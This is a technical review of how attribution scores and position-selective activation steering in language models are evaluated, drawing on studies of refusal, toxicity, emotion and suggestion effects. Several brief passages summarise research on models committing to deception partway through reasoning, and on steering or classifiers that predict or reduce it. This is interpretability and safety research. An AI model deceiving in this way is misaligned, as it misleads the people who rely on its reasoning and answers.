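Suppose a model refuses a request if its reasoning contains token A ("illegal") or token B ("dangerous"), and it has written both, A first. Let a and b be 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent. The probability of refusal is then

f = a + b − ab

which is 1 here. Removing A leaves f(0, 1) = 1, so its leave-one-out score is 0. The gradient for A is 1 − b, which is also 0. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both variables equal α and the gradient is 1 − α, so integrated gradients gives A a score of 1/2. The Shapley value is 1/2 as well, because A adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. B gets the same scores by symmetry.

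Resampling gives the two tokens different scores. If 60% of continuations ended in refusal just before the model wrote A, all of them do afterwards, so the refusal rate changes by 0.4 at A and does not change at B.

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampling | 0.4 | 0 |

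All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out tests whether the refusal would survive without the token, and it would. Resampling measures whether writing the token made a refusal more likely than it had just been, which depends on what else the model might have written. If the model had been certain to write B in any case, the refusal rate would have been 1 before A, and neither token would have raised it. The formula for f doesn't determine the attention weights.

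### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores match the effect of actually changing the tokens. The usual check is a deletion test, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define for a reply Y to an input X:

top-k drop = log p(Y given X) − log p(Y given X without the k highest-scoring parts)

A larger drop means the reply depended more on the parts the score picked out. In a second test, they delete many random sets of tokens, predict the effect of each deletion by adding up token scores, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects.

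In the example above, deleting either token alone produces no drop, but deleting both removes the reason to refuse. A deletion test with k = 1 would therefore make both tokens look unimportant.

Deletion can also mislead because models are seldom trained on text with arbitrary words missing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call a score faithful only if it predicts the effect of an intervention and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. Otherwise, the drop after a deletion may only reflect the unfamiliar input. They train a model on text with masked tokens so that missing tokens are familiar. They work for Guide Labs, which built such a model, but ordinary models do have the problem they describe. A score that passes a deletion test may still fail to predict the effect of steering, which changes a hidden state rather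 than the text.

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights are convenient attribution scores because the model already computes them. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested them in BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. They compared how attention ranked the words with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leave-one-out. On posts about hockey or baseball, it was at most 0.14 for either.

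They also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and often found them. For one negative review, the model had attended mostly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the model's score at 0.01.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model, not the attention weights alone. They also found alternative weights by training for them, but those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. They concluded that attention might still be useful. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention predicted a word's importance only noisily, and that gradient-based rankings often predicted the effect of changing the attention weights better than the weights did.

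This dispute mostly concerned text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, whereas a transformer has hundreds of heads. But one of Jain and Wallace's results probably applies to transformers too. In a simpler network, where each position held information only about its own word, τ between attention and the gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews. The low values in BiLSTMs therefore seem to come largely from mixing, because once a position also holds information about its neighbours, attention to that position is no longer attention to the word there. Transformers also mix information between positions, and they do so at every layer.

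A recent experiment shows how badly a simple attention measure can do in a transformer. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-4B a command-line tool that always failed. After repeated failures, they inserted a message and measured how much the model attended to it:

| Message | Average attention | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
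| None | – | 8% |
| Technical notice | 0.250 | 8% |
| Reassurance in the first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Same reassurance, impersonal wording | 0.466 | 14% |
| First-person reassurance with its words shuffled | 0.548 | 8% |

The shuffled message drew the most attention but had no effect on how often the model gave up. Santana and Vico suggest that more unusual wording drew more attention. They measured attention in one late layer and averaged it over all heads, so the heads that passed on the useful information could have been in other layers or hidden by the averaging.

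Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that choosing the heads makes a large difference. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head:

score of a passage = Σ over heads of coefficient × that head's attention to the passage

AT2 fits its coefficients to the effects of real deletions, using 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each. On new texts, it did about as well as a method that needs many deletions for every text, and it took less than half the time of a single pass through the model. It beat both gradients and averaged attention, which did particularly badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

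Attention thus contains usable information about the effects of deletion, but an unweighted average can obscure it. AT2 predicts how hiding part of a text would affect an existing reply, which doesn't make it a detector of decisions. Predicting jumps towards deception is harder, and Merrill and Srivastava got only modest results when they trained classifiers on attention features to do it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to the reasoning of a distilled DeepSeek model. Hiding one thought in that reasoning leaves the later thoughts it led to in place, so a plan can receive a low score if the calculations that followed from it are still visible.

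### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two of the formal axioms satisfied by integrated gradients and SHAP cause problems, even though satisfying such axioms makes these methods seem better founded than attention. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. Linearity requires that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

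Suppose a model f has one input, with value 1, and the baseline is 0. By completeness, the score must be f(1) − f(0). If f rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at 0.8 and then falls to 1 at the input, the score is +1, but a small increase in the input lowers the output. A second model that rises steadily from 0 to 1 also gets +1, and there the same increase raises the output. The score therefore doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output.

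The theorem generalises this. Someone wants to use a score to decide which of two ways a model behaves when one input varies within some range. For any complete and linear method,

true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

where both rates are for the least favourable model. A coin toss does equally well. The result needs two further conditions. The possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it, which neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. And the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range.

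The theorem shows that misleading models exist but doesn't show that training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient could do better on tabular data but not on images. The plain gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes, but it can miss a large change, as the two-token example shows.

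The theorem doesn't apply when a test moves a token all the way to the baseline, as some deletion tests do, because the condition on the baseline fails. Scores can still disagree with deletion, as integrated gradients did for A and B. Steering usually moves a hidden state a limited distance and often leaves it far from a baseline of zeros, so it is closer to the case that the theorem covers.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which is similar to resampling. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead learn scores from the effects of interventions. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, they train a ranking of a model's components so that keeping only the top ones preserves the model's behaviour, however many are kept. They point out that the theorem doesn't restrict such a method, since its scores need not satisfy the axioms. On a public benchmark for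 finding the components behind a behaviour, their method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

### Testing scores against interventions

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared scores directly with the effects of steering. They worked with GPT-2 Small and short film reviews, and scored 116 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's layer-7 states. The scores measured how much each feature contributed, at the last token, to a probe's verdict on whether the review was positive. They then pushed each feature and recorded how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. The table gives the rank correlations between the size of the score and the size of the effect:

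| Score | Push at the last token | Push at every token |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods, linear probe | 0.256 | 0.241 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.279 | 0.210 |
| Integrated gradients, neural-network probe | 0.278 | 0.152 |
| Gradient times input, neural-network probe | 0.197 | 0.195 |

In the right-hand column, the scores describe one position, but the intervention changes all of them. Removing this mismatch strengthened the correlations, but they remained weak. The scores were no use for predicting direction, since the correlations for the last token were between −0.16 and −0.03 when the scores' signs were included. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

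With the neural-network probe, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more than they correlated with the effects, so agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

The study is weaker evidence against the methods than these numbers make it seem. The scores explain the probe, but the effects are measured in GPT-2. If the probe relies on features that GPT-2 hardly uses, even a perfect explanation of the probe will predict GPT-2's behaviour badly. This is a known problem, since features that can be read from a model don't always work for steering it. The study also ranks features rather than positions, and it uses a very small, old model.

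A more favourable result comes from a method designed for models that write one token at a time. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from the problem that a gradient can be zero even though a larger change would matter. HETA combines three quantities:

score = attention flow to the predicted token × (0.5 × curvature + 0.5 × effect of masking the token)

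Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes. On a test in which the model has to connect related words across distracting sentences, HETA had a Soft-NC score of 10.3 with GPT-J, and the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. Soft-NC measures how far the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. HETA already includes the effect of masking each token, so this test favours it somewhat.

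Another reported result can't be right as described. Pramanik and colleagues report values of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA on a measure that cannot exceed 1. They define the measure as the share of attribution on relevant text minus the share on irrelevant text, with all shares adding up to 1.

HETA also fails on the two-token example, where it would give both tokens a score of 0. Its formula uses each token's own curvature, which is 0 for both A and B, and masking either one alone changes nothing. The interaction appears only in the cross term −ab, which the formula leaves out.

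### Why do spaces and line breaks score highly?

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models stories about moral disputes and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The added sentence lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 of its responses found only 113 that acknowledged the suggestion.

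To find where the suggestion took effect, the researchers kept each response fixed and trained a small network to edit the hidden states at a middle layer. The edits had to make the model predict each next token as if the suggestion had been added or removed. The researchers then used integrated gradients to score the edit at each position.

In the other model, Gemma-4-E4B, four-space indents were among the top 5% of scores 29.5% of the time and blank lines 23.1%, compared with 5% for an average token. The pattern was much weaker in the DeepSeek model, where full stops (5.3%) and commas (4.3%) were close to average, while words such as "wrong" (34.1%) and "user" (28.0%) were in the top 5% much more often.

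High scores on delimiters may be noise. Attention weights have to sum to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. It may also put a high weight on a position whose value vector is almost zero, which adds very little to its output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence of a different problem with many popular methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which give weight to suppressor variables. These variables have no statistical association with the target. For example, if one input is a signal plus interference and another is the interference alone, a good model subtracts the second from the first. The second input contains no information about the signal, but changing it changes the output. A high score on that input would mislead someone looking for evidence about the signal, but not someone looking for a place to intervene.

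Alternatively, the model may store information at delimiters for later tokens to use. To test this, Im and colleagues patched the hidden states at delimiters between runs with and without the suggestion, using the original models without the editing network. Copying the states at whitespace tokens closed 11.4% of the gap between Gemma's two sets of predictions. Across the sets of tokens they tried in the two models, copying closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as copying the states at the same number of random positions, which pure noise would not produce. The remaining gap is expected because later tokens can still attend to the suggestion in the prompt.

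Changing the state at an indent alters the prediction of the next word as well as the information available to later positions. Many words are often plausible at the start of a line, so part of the 11.4% may come from those first words and involve no storage. A stricter test would copy only the stored keys and values at the delimiters, ignore the next token, and compare the result with copying at ordinary words. Storage at delimiters would fit the rhyming experiments, where some Gemma models relied on the line break and Qwen3-32B did not.

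The scores tracked the effect of removing an edit reasonably well, with a median rank correlation of 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in the DeepSeek model. The size of the edit alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. But each correlation covers only ten edits per response, and Im and colleagues picked five of those for their high scores, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. The correlation was lower when they included every token.

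### One reply or all possible replies

Most of these tests measure how a change affects text that already exists. Safety researchers usually want to know how it affects the share of replies that refuse, deceive or cause harm. An invented example, in which a model has only two ways to refuse, shows how far apart these can be:

| Prompt | "Sorry, I can't help." | "I won't do that." | Complies | All refusals |
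|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without "please" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without "poison" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Suppose the model replied "Sorry, I can't help." Leave-one-out on the log probability of that reply gives "please" a score of log(0.60 / 0.10) ≈ 1.8 and "poison" a score of 0. Yet removing "please" doesn't change how often the model refuses, while removing "poison" makes it comply three and a half times as often. The score correctly measures how much each word affects the probability of that exact reply, but it identifies the wrong word for anyone interested in refusal.

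Keeping the text fixed also leaves out indirect effects, as masking does in *Thought Anchors*. A small shift in the probabilities of one early token can lead to a different continuation when the model samples, but in a fixed text the next token stays the same.

In principle, f could be the probability of the outcome itself. Its gradient is

gradient of outcome rate = average over sampled replies of (1 if the outcome occurs, otherwise 0) × gradient of log p(reply)

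This requires sampling many replies for each text, which uses up most of the computation that attribution would otherwise save. Training can spread that computation over many texts. Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to score a model's weights by their effect on refusals, as rated by a judge. Restoring the top-ranked 1% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's weights to their values before fine-tuning removed refusals. These scores apply to every conversation because the weights stay the same, but the 200th token differs from one conversation to the next. A similar method for token positions would have to learn a rule that works on new text, as AT2 does with its head coefficients, but train that rule on outcomes instead of fixed replies.

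## Which rules for choosing where to steer have been compared, and which won?

Resampling takes too much computation to run while a model is generating a response, and attribution scores don't reliably predict what a change would do. Papers on position-selective steering therefore mostly use simple rules that can be applied token by token. Choosing high-entropy positions won one broad comparison, and choosing positions by their distance from the target behaviour won a later one. Part of each win may come from how the intervention works, and neither comparison tests whether the winning rule finds where the model makes a decision.

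### The rules

| Rule | Steers a token when |
|---|---|
| Random | a biased coin lands heads |
| First w tokens | it is among the first w tokens of the reply |
| High entropy | the model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold |
| Rising entropy | that uncertainty has jumped compared with the previous token |
| Attention distance | the model's attention has reached unusually far back |
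| Distance from the target | the hidden state points least towards the wanted behaviour |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = − Σ over tokens v of p(v) × log p(v)

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, take this rule partly from research on reinforcement learning. One of their sources, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, argues that a minority of high-entropy tokens drives effective training for reasoning. Even if these tokens are the most useful to learn from, models may decide whether to refuse or lie at other tokens.

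The attention rule multiplies each attention weight by how far back it reaches, up to a cap W, and adds up the results:

distance at t = Σ over earlier positions s of attention(t, s) × min(t − s, W)

Hu and colleagues average the weights over heads that usually attend to nearby text, so a high value means that even these heads are attending to more distant text. The rule has to use the preceding token's attention because the token that might be steered has not been generated yet.

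*GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient attribution to choose the steering direction, not the positions to steer. For each of 50 examples, it applies integrated gradients to find the three input tokens that most favour a preferred answer over a bad one, and the three that most favour the bad one. It replaces each set with neutral tokens, records how the hidden state at the end of the input changes, and combines the changes into one steering direction per layer. It then adds that direction at every position.

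Steering tokens chosen by integrated gradients worked better than steering tokens chosen at random. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 59.75% with tokens chosen by integrated gradients, 52.81% with random tokens and 50.08% without steering. Nguyen and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-7B at the last prompt token only. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 53.86%, compared with 59.85% when they steered every token and 51.41% without steering. Steering one token thus gave 29% of the gain from steering every token, but the numbers of tokens steered were so unequal that this is weak evidence about which positions matter.

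### Entropy against random, early and attention-based rules

Hu and colleagues leave the hidden states alone and change the probabilities of the next token. They train a value model, a second network that estimates from an unfinished reply how good the whole reply will be. At each selected position, it scores the ten most probable next tokens, and the software reweights them:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp( β × value of the text ending in y )

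The strength β is 1 in the main experiments. The model's own probabilities are unchanged at positions not selected for steering. Scoring ten candidates at every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, so selecting positions saves computation even if steering all of them does no harm.

A perfect value model would give something like a commitment profile for reward, without the resampling. The one Hu and colleagues trained is cruder. They used about 117,000 instructions with replies, each scored by a reward model (a network that predicts which replies people prefer). They required only that a reply's token values average to its reward, which leaves the value at any single token unconstrained. When they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" halfway through a reply, the values dropped sharply there. This shows that the model can detect bad text already in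 the reply, which is easier than anticipating it.

The comparison used two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Each rule's threshold was varied so that it steered from a few tokens to most of them, and a separate reward model scored the replies. Steering where entropy was high scored best across nearly the whole range, and random selection scored lower than it throughout. Steering the first w tokens was competitive on harmful requests when few tokens were steered, but it soon stopped improving as more were added, and it did worse on ordinary instructions. The attention rule gave smaller and less consistent gains.

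On harmful requests, the entropy rule selected mostly early tokens, so the two rules selected many of the same positions. This fits the finding that the opening words of a reply largely determine whether a base model refuses. On ordinary instructions, the entropy rule selected tokens that were spread more evenly.

In larger experiments with the entropy rule alone, most models scored highest when Hu and colleagues steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B, this selective steering scored 6.20 on ordinary instructions, compared with 4.16 for steering every token. On harmful requests, however, selective steering scored 12.66 and full steering 12.86, and full steering was also slightly ahead for the two other models in that comparison. Selecting tokens therefore saved computation on harmful requests but did not improve the reward score.

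### Why entropy may win for a mechanical reason

The reweighting formula favours uncertain tokens whatever they mean. If the value model prefers the less likely of two tokens, the advantage in value it needs to make them equally likely is

required gap = log( p of the likelier token / p of the other ) / β

At strength 1, overturning a preference of 0.99 to 0.01 takes a gap of about 4.6. Overturning 0.5 to 0.3 takes about 0.5. The table shows how often the model would write the less likely token of the pair, for different gaps in its favour:

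| Gap in value | Model's probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 | Model's probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 62% |
| 2 | 7% | 82% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 98% |

Steering a token the model is already confident about usually changes nothing, so a rule that skips those tokens has more effect for the same amount of steering. If a third token has the remaining 0.2 probability in the right-hand column, the entropy is about 1.03 nats. The threshold that worked best for Hu and colleagues was typically around 1.0.

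When steering does change a confident token, the result is often a mistake, because the model is usually confident for a good reason, such as grammar. If a reply contains 150 tokens like those in the middle column, and the value model wrongly favours the alternative by 2 each time, the expected number of odd choices rises from 1.5 to about 10. This could explain why full steering did worse on ordinary instructions, and why raising β sometimes made replies much worse under full steering, while selective steering worked well at higher strengths.

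So the entropy rule finds places where this intervention has a large effect and does little damage. The model may also be deciding something at some of them, but the comparison can't tell these apart from places where the intervention simply works well. One way to distinguish them could be to allow each rule the same total change in next-token probabilities, rather than the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain tokens need not be relevant to safety, and that some confident ones may have large effects later in the sequence.

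### Random steering and the first few tokens

Random selection looks better when the intervention shifts the hidden state. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering a random half of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity achieved by steering all of them. When they made the model sound afraid or sad, they had to steer 70% of tokens to keep over 75% of the full effect.

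Steering a small random share of tokens affects toxicity much more than fear. On Gemma 2 2B, steering a random 11% of tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.122, almost half of the 0.263 reduction from steering 87%. The same two percentages raised the fear score by 0.012 and 0.251, so a rule for choosing tokens has less room to improve on random selection for toxicity than for fear.

The paper also tests a leading window, which steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens of a reply, and reports that random selection did better. At a coin probability of 0.5, random selection raised fear on Llama-3.1-8B about twice as much as a 32-token window did. But the two methods didn't steer the same number of tokens. The window method flips one coin per reply and steers either the whole window or nothing. At the same probability, random selection steered 49% of Gemma's tokens, while the 32-token window steered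 13% and the 64-token window 26%. According to an appendix that lists these shares for Gemma, the methods have no consistent ranking once the shares match.

Even that comparison is hard on the window, because the single coin leaves many replies completely untouched. Those replies contribute no change on average. Dividing the window's effect by the coin probability therefore estimates what it would achieve if it steered the opening of every reply. The window rows below pool the five probabilities in the appendix in this way, and the random rows are as reported:

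| Rule, Gemma 2 2B | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 32 tokens of every reply (estimate) | 29% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Random | 29% | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| First 64 tokens of every reply (estimate) | 55% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Random | 49% | 0.24 | 0.11 |

On these estimates, steering the opening works at least as well as steering at random, and for fear it looks better. These differences are uncertain because the standard deviations are around 0.02 to 0.04 and the results come from one small model. The evidence that random selection beats steering the opening is even weaker. For toxicity, steering the second 32 tokens adds almost nothing, similar to the early plateau Hu and colleagues found on harmful requests.

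All these figures use a steering strength the team calibrated for full steering. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so comparisons at a fixed strength may understate how well any sparse rule can work.

### Steering the tokens furthest from the target

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. Every rule used the same steering direction, strength and layer. They tuned each rule to steer the same target share of tokens, using prompts separate from the test prompts. On the test prompts, the actual shares stayed within 0.04 of the target. The steering aimed to reduce toxicity, fear and sadness in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

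Their simpler new rule measures how far the hidden state already points in the wanted direction, and steers the tokens with the lowest values. Their other rule adds a memory of recent tokens, like a thermostat that responds to how long a room has been cold as well as to its present temperature. It measures alignment in standard deviations from its usual average and aims for 0.75:

error = 0.75 − alignment

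recent error = 0.8 × previous recent error + 0.2 × error

steering probability = base rate + error + 0.2 × recent error, kept between 0 and 1

The base rate is set to meet the budget. Suppose it is −0.4 and a token has an alignment of 0.25, which gives it an error of 0.5. The steering probability is then 0.12 if the preceding text was on target, with a recent error of 0, and 0.36 if it had drifted, with a recent error of 1.5.

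With these settings, the current token still has the most influence on the steering probability, since one standard deviation of alignment moves it by slightly more than 1. In a test on Gemma with half of the tokens steered, toxicity fell by 0.24 with both error terms, 0.21 with the current error alone, 0.15 with the recent error alone and 0.12 with a constant probability, so memory seems to help a little. Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that the feedback loop is stable, but the proof assumes a steering probability strictly between 0 and 1. If alignment follows a bell curve, at most about 37% of tokens would meet that condition.

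At the smallest budgets, both new rules shifted behaviour two to three times as much as the entropy rules and random selection did. The gap closed as the budget grew, because any rule can then steer nearly every token. Steering about half of the tokens with the feedback rule gave 89% to 92% of the full effect on emotions.

The new rules also did the least damage to the text. The table gives perplexity for Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions while the team steered it away from toxicity:

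| Rule | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Least aligned | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| High entropy | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |

Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. The new rules were the only ones whose answers two AI judges preferred to unsteered ones at all three budgets. Steering towards fear or sadness, however, usually made the answers worse, whichever rule chose the tokens.

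The size of the advantage depends on the set-up. Steering with a constant probability, which amounts to random selection, lowered toxicity by 0.12 in the test above. In the team's earlier paper, randomly steering half of Gemma's tokens at the same nominal strength lowered it by 0.237. The later test used shorter replies and a different selection of prompts, and the two papers built their steering directions from different sets of texts.

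### Equal strength is not an equal push

The least-aligned rule has a mechanical advantage too. After each push, the software limits the component of the hidden state along the steering direction to a range from 0 to 40. For toxicity, the direction points towards toxic text, and the strength on Gemma is −35. Leaving aside a separate step that restores the vector's length, this is what happens to three invented tokens:

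| Component before | After the push | After the limit | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 3 | 3 | −35 |
| 5 | −30 | 0 | −5 |
| −10 | −45 | 0 | +10 |

Only the token that leaned strongly towards toxicity gets the full push. The one that leaned slightly barely moves, and the one that already pointed away moves back. A rule that picks the least aligned tokens steers where the push takes full effect, while random and entropy rules use some of their steering on tokens where it doesn't. The rules therefore had the same nominal strength but probably changed the hidden states by different amounts.

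This can't be the whole explanation, because the new rules also led for emotions on Llama-3.1-8B. The strength there was only 2.5 to 3, so the upper limit of 40 would rarely have mattered unless the components were already close to it. The explanation also doesn't account for the lower perplexity, since larger changes would ordinarily raise it.

Other methods adjust the size of the push instead of switching it on and off. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, calculate the smallest push that brings the hidden state to a chosen cosine similarity s with the direction. If a is the state's component along the direction and b is the length of the rest, then

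push = max( 0, b × s / √(1 − s²) − a )

With b = 10 and s = 0.5, a token with a = 2 needs a push of about 3.8 and a token with a = 7 needs none. Like the least-aligned rule, this formula doesn't change states that are already aligned. But Yu and colleagues search for a position only among the last token of the prompt and its two neighbours, so their search can't show where in a long reply steering works best.

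*Steer Like the LLM* trains a small function to set the steering strength at each token from the hidden state, imitating the effect an instruction in the prompt would have there. The function can return exactly zero, so it can select which tokens to steer without a fixed budget. The method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, but the methods differ in more than which tokens they steer.

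### Why the studies disagree about entropy

Hu and colleagues found that choosing where to steer by entropy worked clearly better than choosing at random, while Eshraghi and colleagues found little or no advantage at small budgets in *Right Token, Right Time*. The most likely reason is timing. If a model is unsure whether to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", Hu and colleagues reweight that choice directly. Eshraghi and colleagues intervene in a middle layer, before the model has computed its probabilities for the next token, so their rule has to use the entropy from the previous step. By the time it reacts to the uncertainty, the model has already written "Sure", and steering can affect only what follows. They point out that any entropy rule that runs the model once per token has this delay.

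The interventions also differ in how they affect the rest of the text. Reweighting changes the choice of one token and leaves the hidden states already computed unchanged. Changing a hidden state also affects later tokens, so it can matter even where the next word is certain.

The sampling temperature also differed. Hu and colleagues used 1, while Eshraghi and colleagues used 0.1 to measure behaviour. If two words have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 at temperature 1, the first becomes about 165 times as likely as the second at 0.1. A small steering push can still reverse that ranking, but if it doesn't, the model writes the same word as before almost every time.

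Entropy may suit methods that reweight the next token, while distance from the target may suit methods that push hidden states. The evidence is thin because each study left out the strongest competing rules from the other. Hu and colleagues did not test distance from the target, and *Right Token, Right Time* did not test a rule based on early position or attention. It also uses only the entropy signal from Hu and colleagues' method, without the value model they used to decide which token to prefer.

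### What the scores leave out

Toxicity and emotion scores apply to a whole passage, and many different words can raise or lower them. In one example from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Gemma or Llama continued the prompt "Keep in mind this". Without steering, the model wrote about programming. With half of the tokens steered towards fear, it wrote a rambling post about catching COVID and being scared of dying, which scored 0.98 for fear, the same as with every token steered. Fear could have entered that text almost anywhere. Eshraghi and colleagues chose their targets because automatic classifiers can score them cleanly. That is sensible for comparing steering budgets, but it makes the targets unlike a refusal or a lie.

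Suppose a model commits to a lie in one 20-token sentence of a 1,200-token chain of thought. A rule that steers a random 20% of tokens would steer about four in that sentence and 236 elsewhere. All 240 could help make the text less toxic, but most of them may do nothing to prevent the lie. A rule could therefore rank first at reducing toxicity and last at preventing deception, or the reverse.

Rewards on harmful requests are closer to a discrete outcome, since a model mostly either helps or refuses. But an average reward mixes how often the model refuses with how good each reply is. If helping without warnings scores −15 and refusing scores 15, an average of 0 could mean that half of the replies refuse, or that every reply helps but includes enough warnings to score 0.

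In Hu and colleagues' comparison of rules, much of what steering improved in one of the two models, the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, was probably basic coherence. When asked for help with stealing a company's data, this model neither helped nor refused, and wrote several paragraphs about how an assistant's job is to help the human. Before steering, it averaged −21.17 on harmful requests and −17.96 on ordinary instructions. A rule can do well at improving coherence without steering near the point where a model decides to refuse.

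## Does steering at the decision point work better than steering elsewhere?

No published study seems to have tested this directly. Merrill and Srivastava lowered deception from 63.0% to 51.9% by steering a model as it was about to commit to deceiving, but they don't report steering an equally long stretch elsewhere. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, applied the same steering at nine positions and found large differences in its effect, but they did not use resampling to locate where the model decided. There is good reason to expect that the best place to steer will often differ from the place where the outcome is settled.

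### Why the decision point may be the wrong place

A jump in the commitment profile doesn't show that steering works best there. Steering well before the jump can still affect it through the stored keys and values, and the model can decide again once steering ends. In the invented backup example, steering could divert the model from the sentence about closing the ticket, but the model could bring up the ticket again two sentences later. The information behind the choice may also be stored in several places, so changing one copy would leave the others intact.

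How widely a model spreads information can vary even between similar tasks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) edited the running state a model keeps while computing products in two small mathematical groups. In one group, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four links together removed 68.7%.

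### Where facts are found and where edits work

The best-known precedent concerns layers, not positions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject's name until the model lost the answer. They then restored the original state at one position, in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

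tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

Next they edited the weights of one layer to make the model state something false instead. Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

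Part of this may be a ceiling effect, because the edits averaged a success score above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, where success varied more, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to store it, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

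The paper's discussion includes a partial exception. Tracing also pointed to a token position, the last token of the subject's name, and editing works better there on average than at other tokens. Localization may therefore be a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer, although nobody had checked this for individual facts at the time.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) found a similar gap between locating an error and correcting it by steering. It studied long calculations in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign at a known position. Across five models and two kinds of problem, the preference for the written sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of errors. Subtracting a "minus" direction at the layers responsible flipped between 4% and 93% of wrongly written minus signs. Phi-4 had the most consistently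 late errors but the lowest flip rate, about 4% on both kinds of problem. About 15 of its layers contribute to writing the sign, and the written sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits, which makes it about 50 million times as probable as the other sign.

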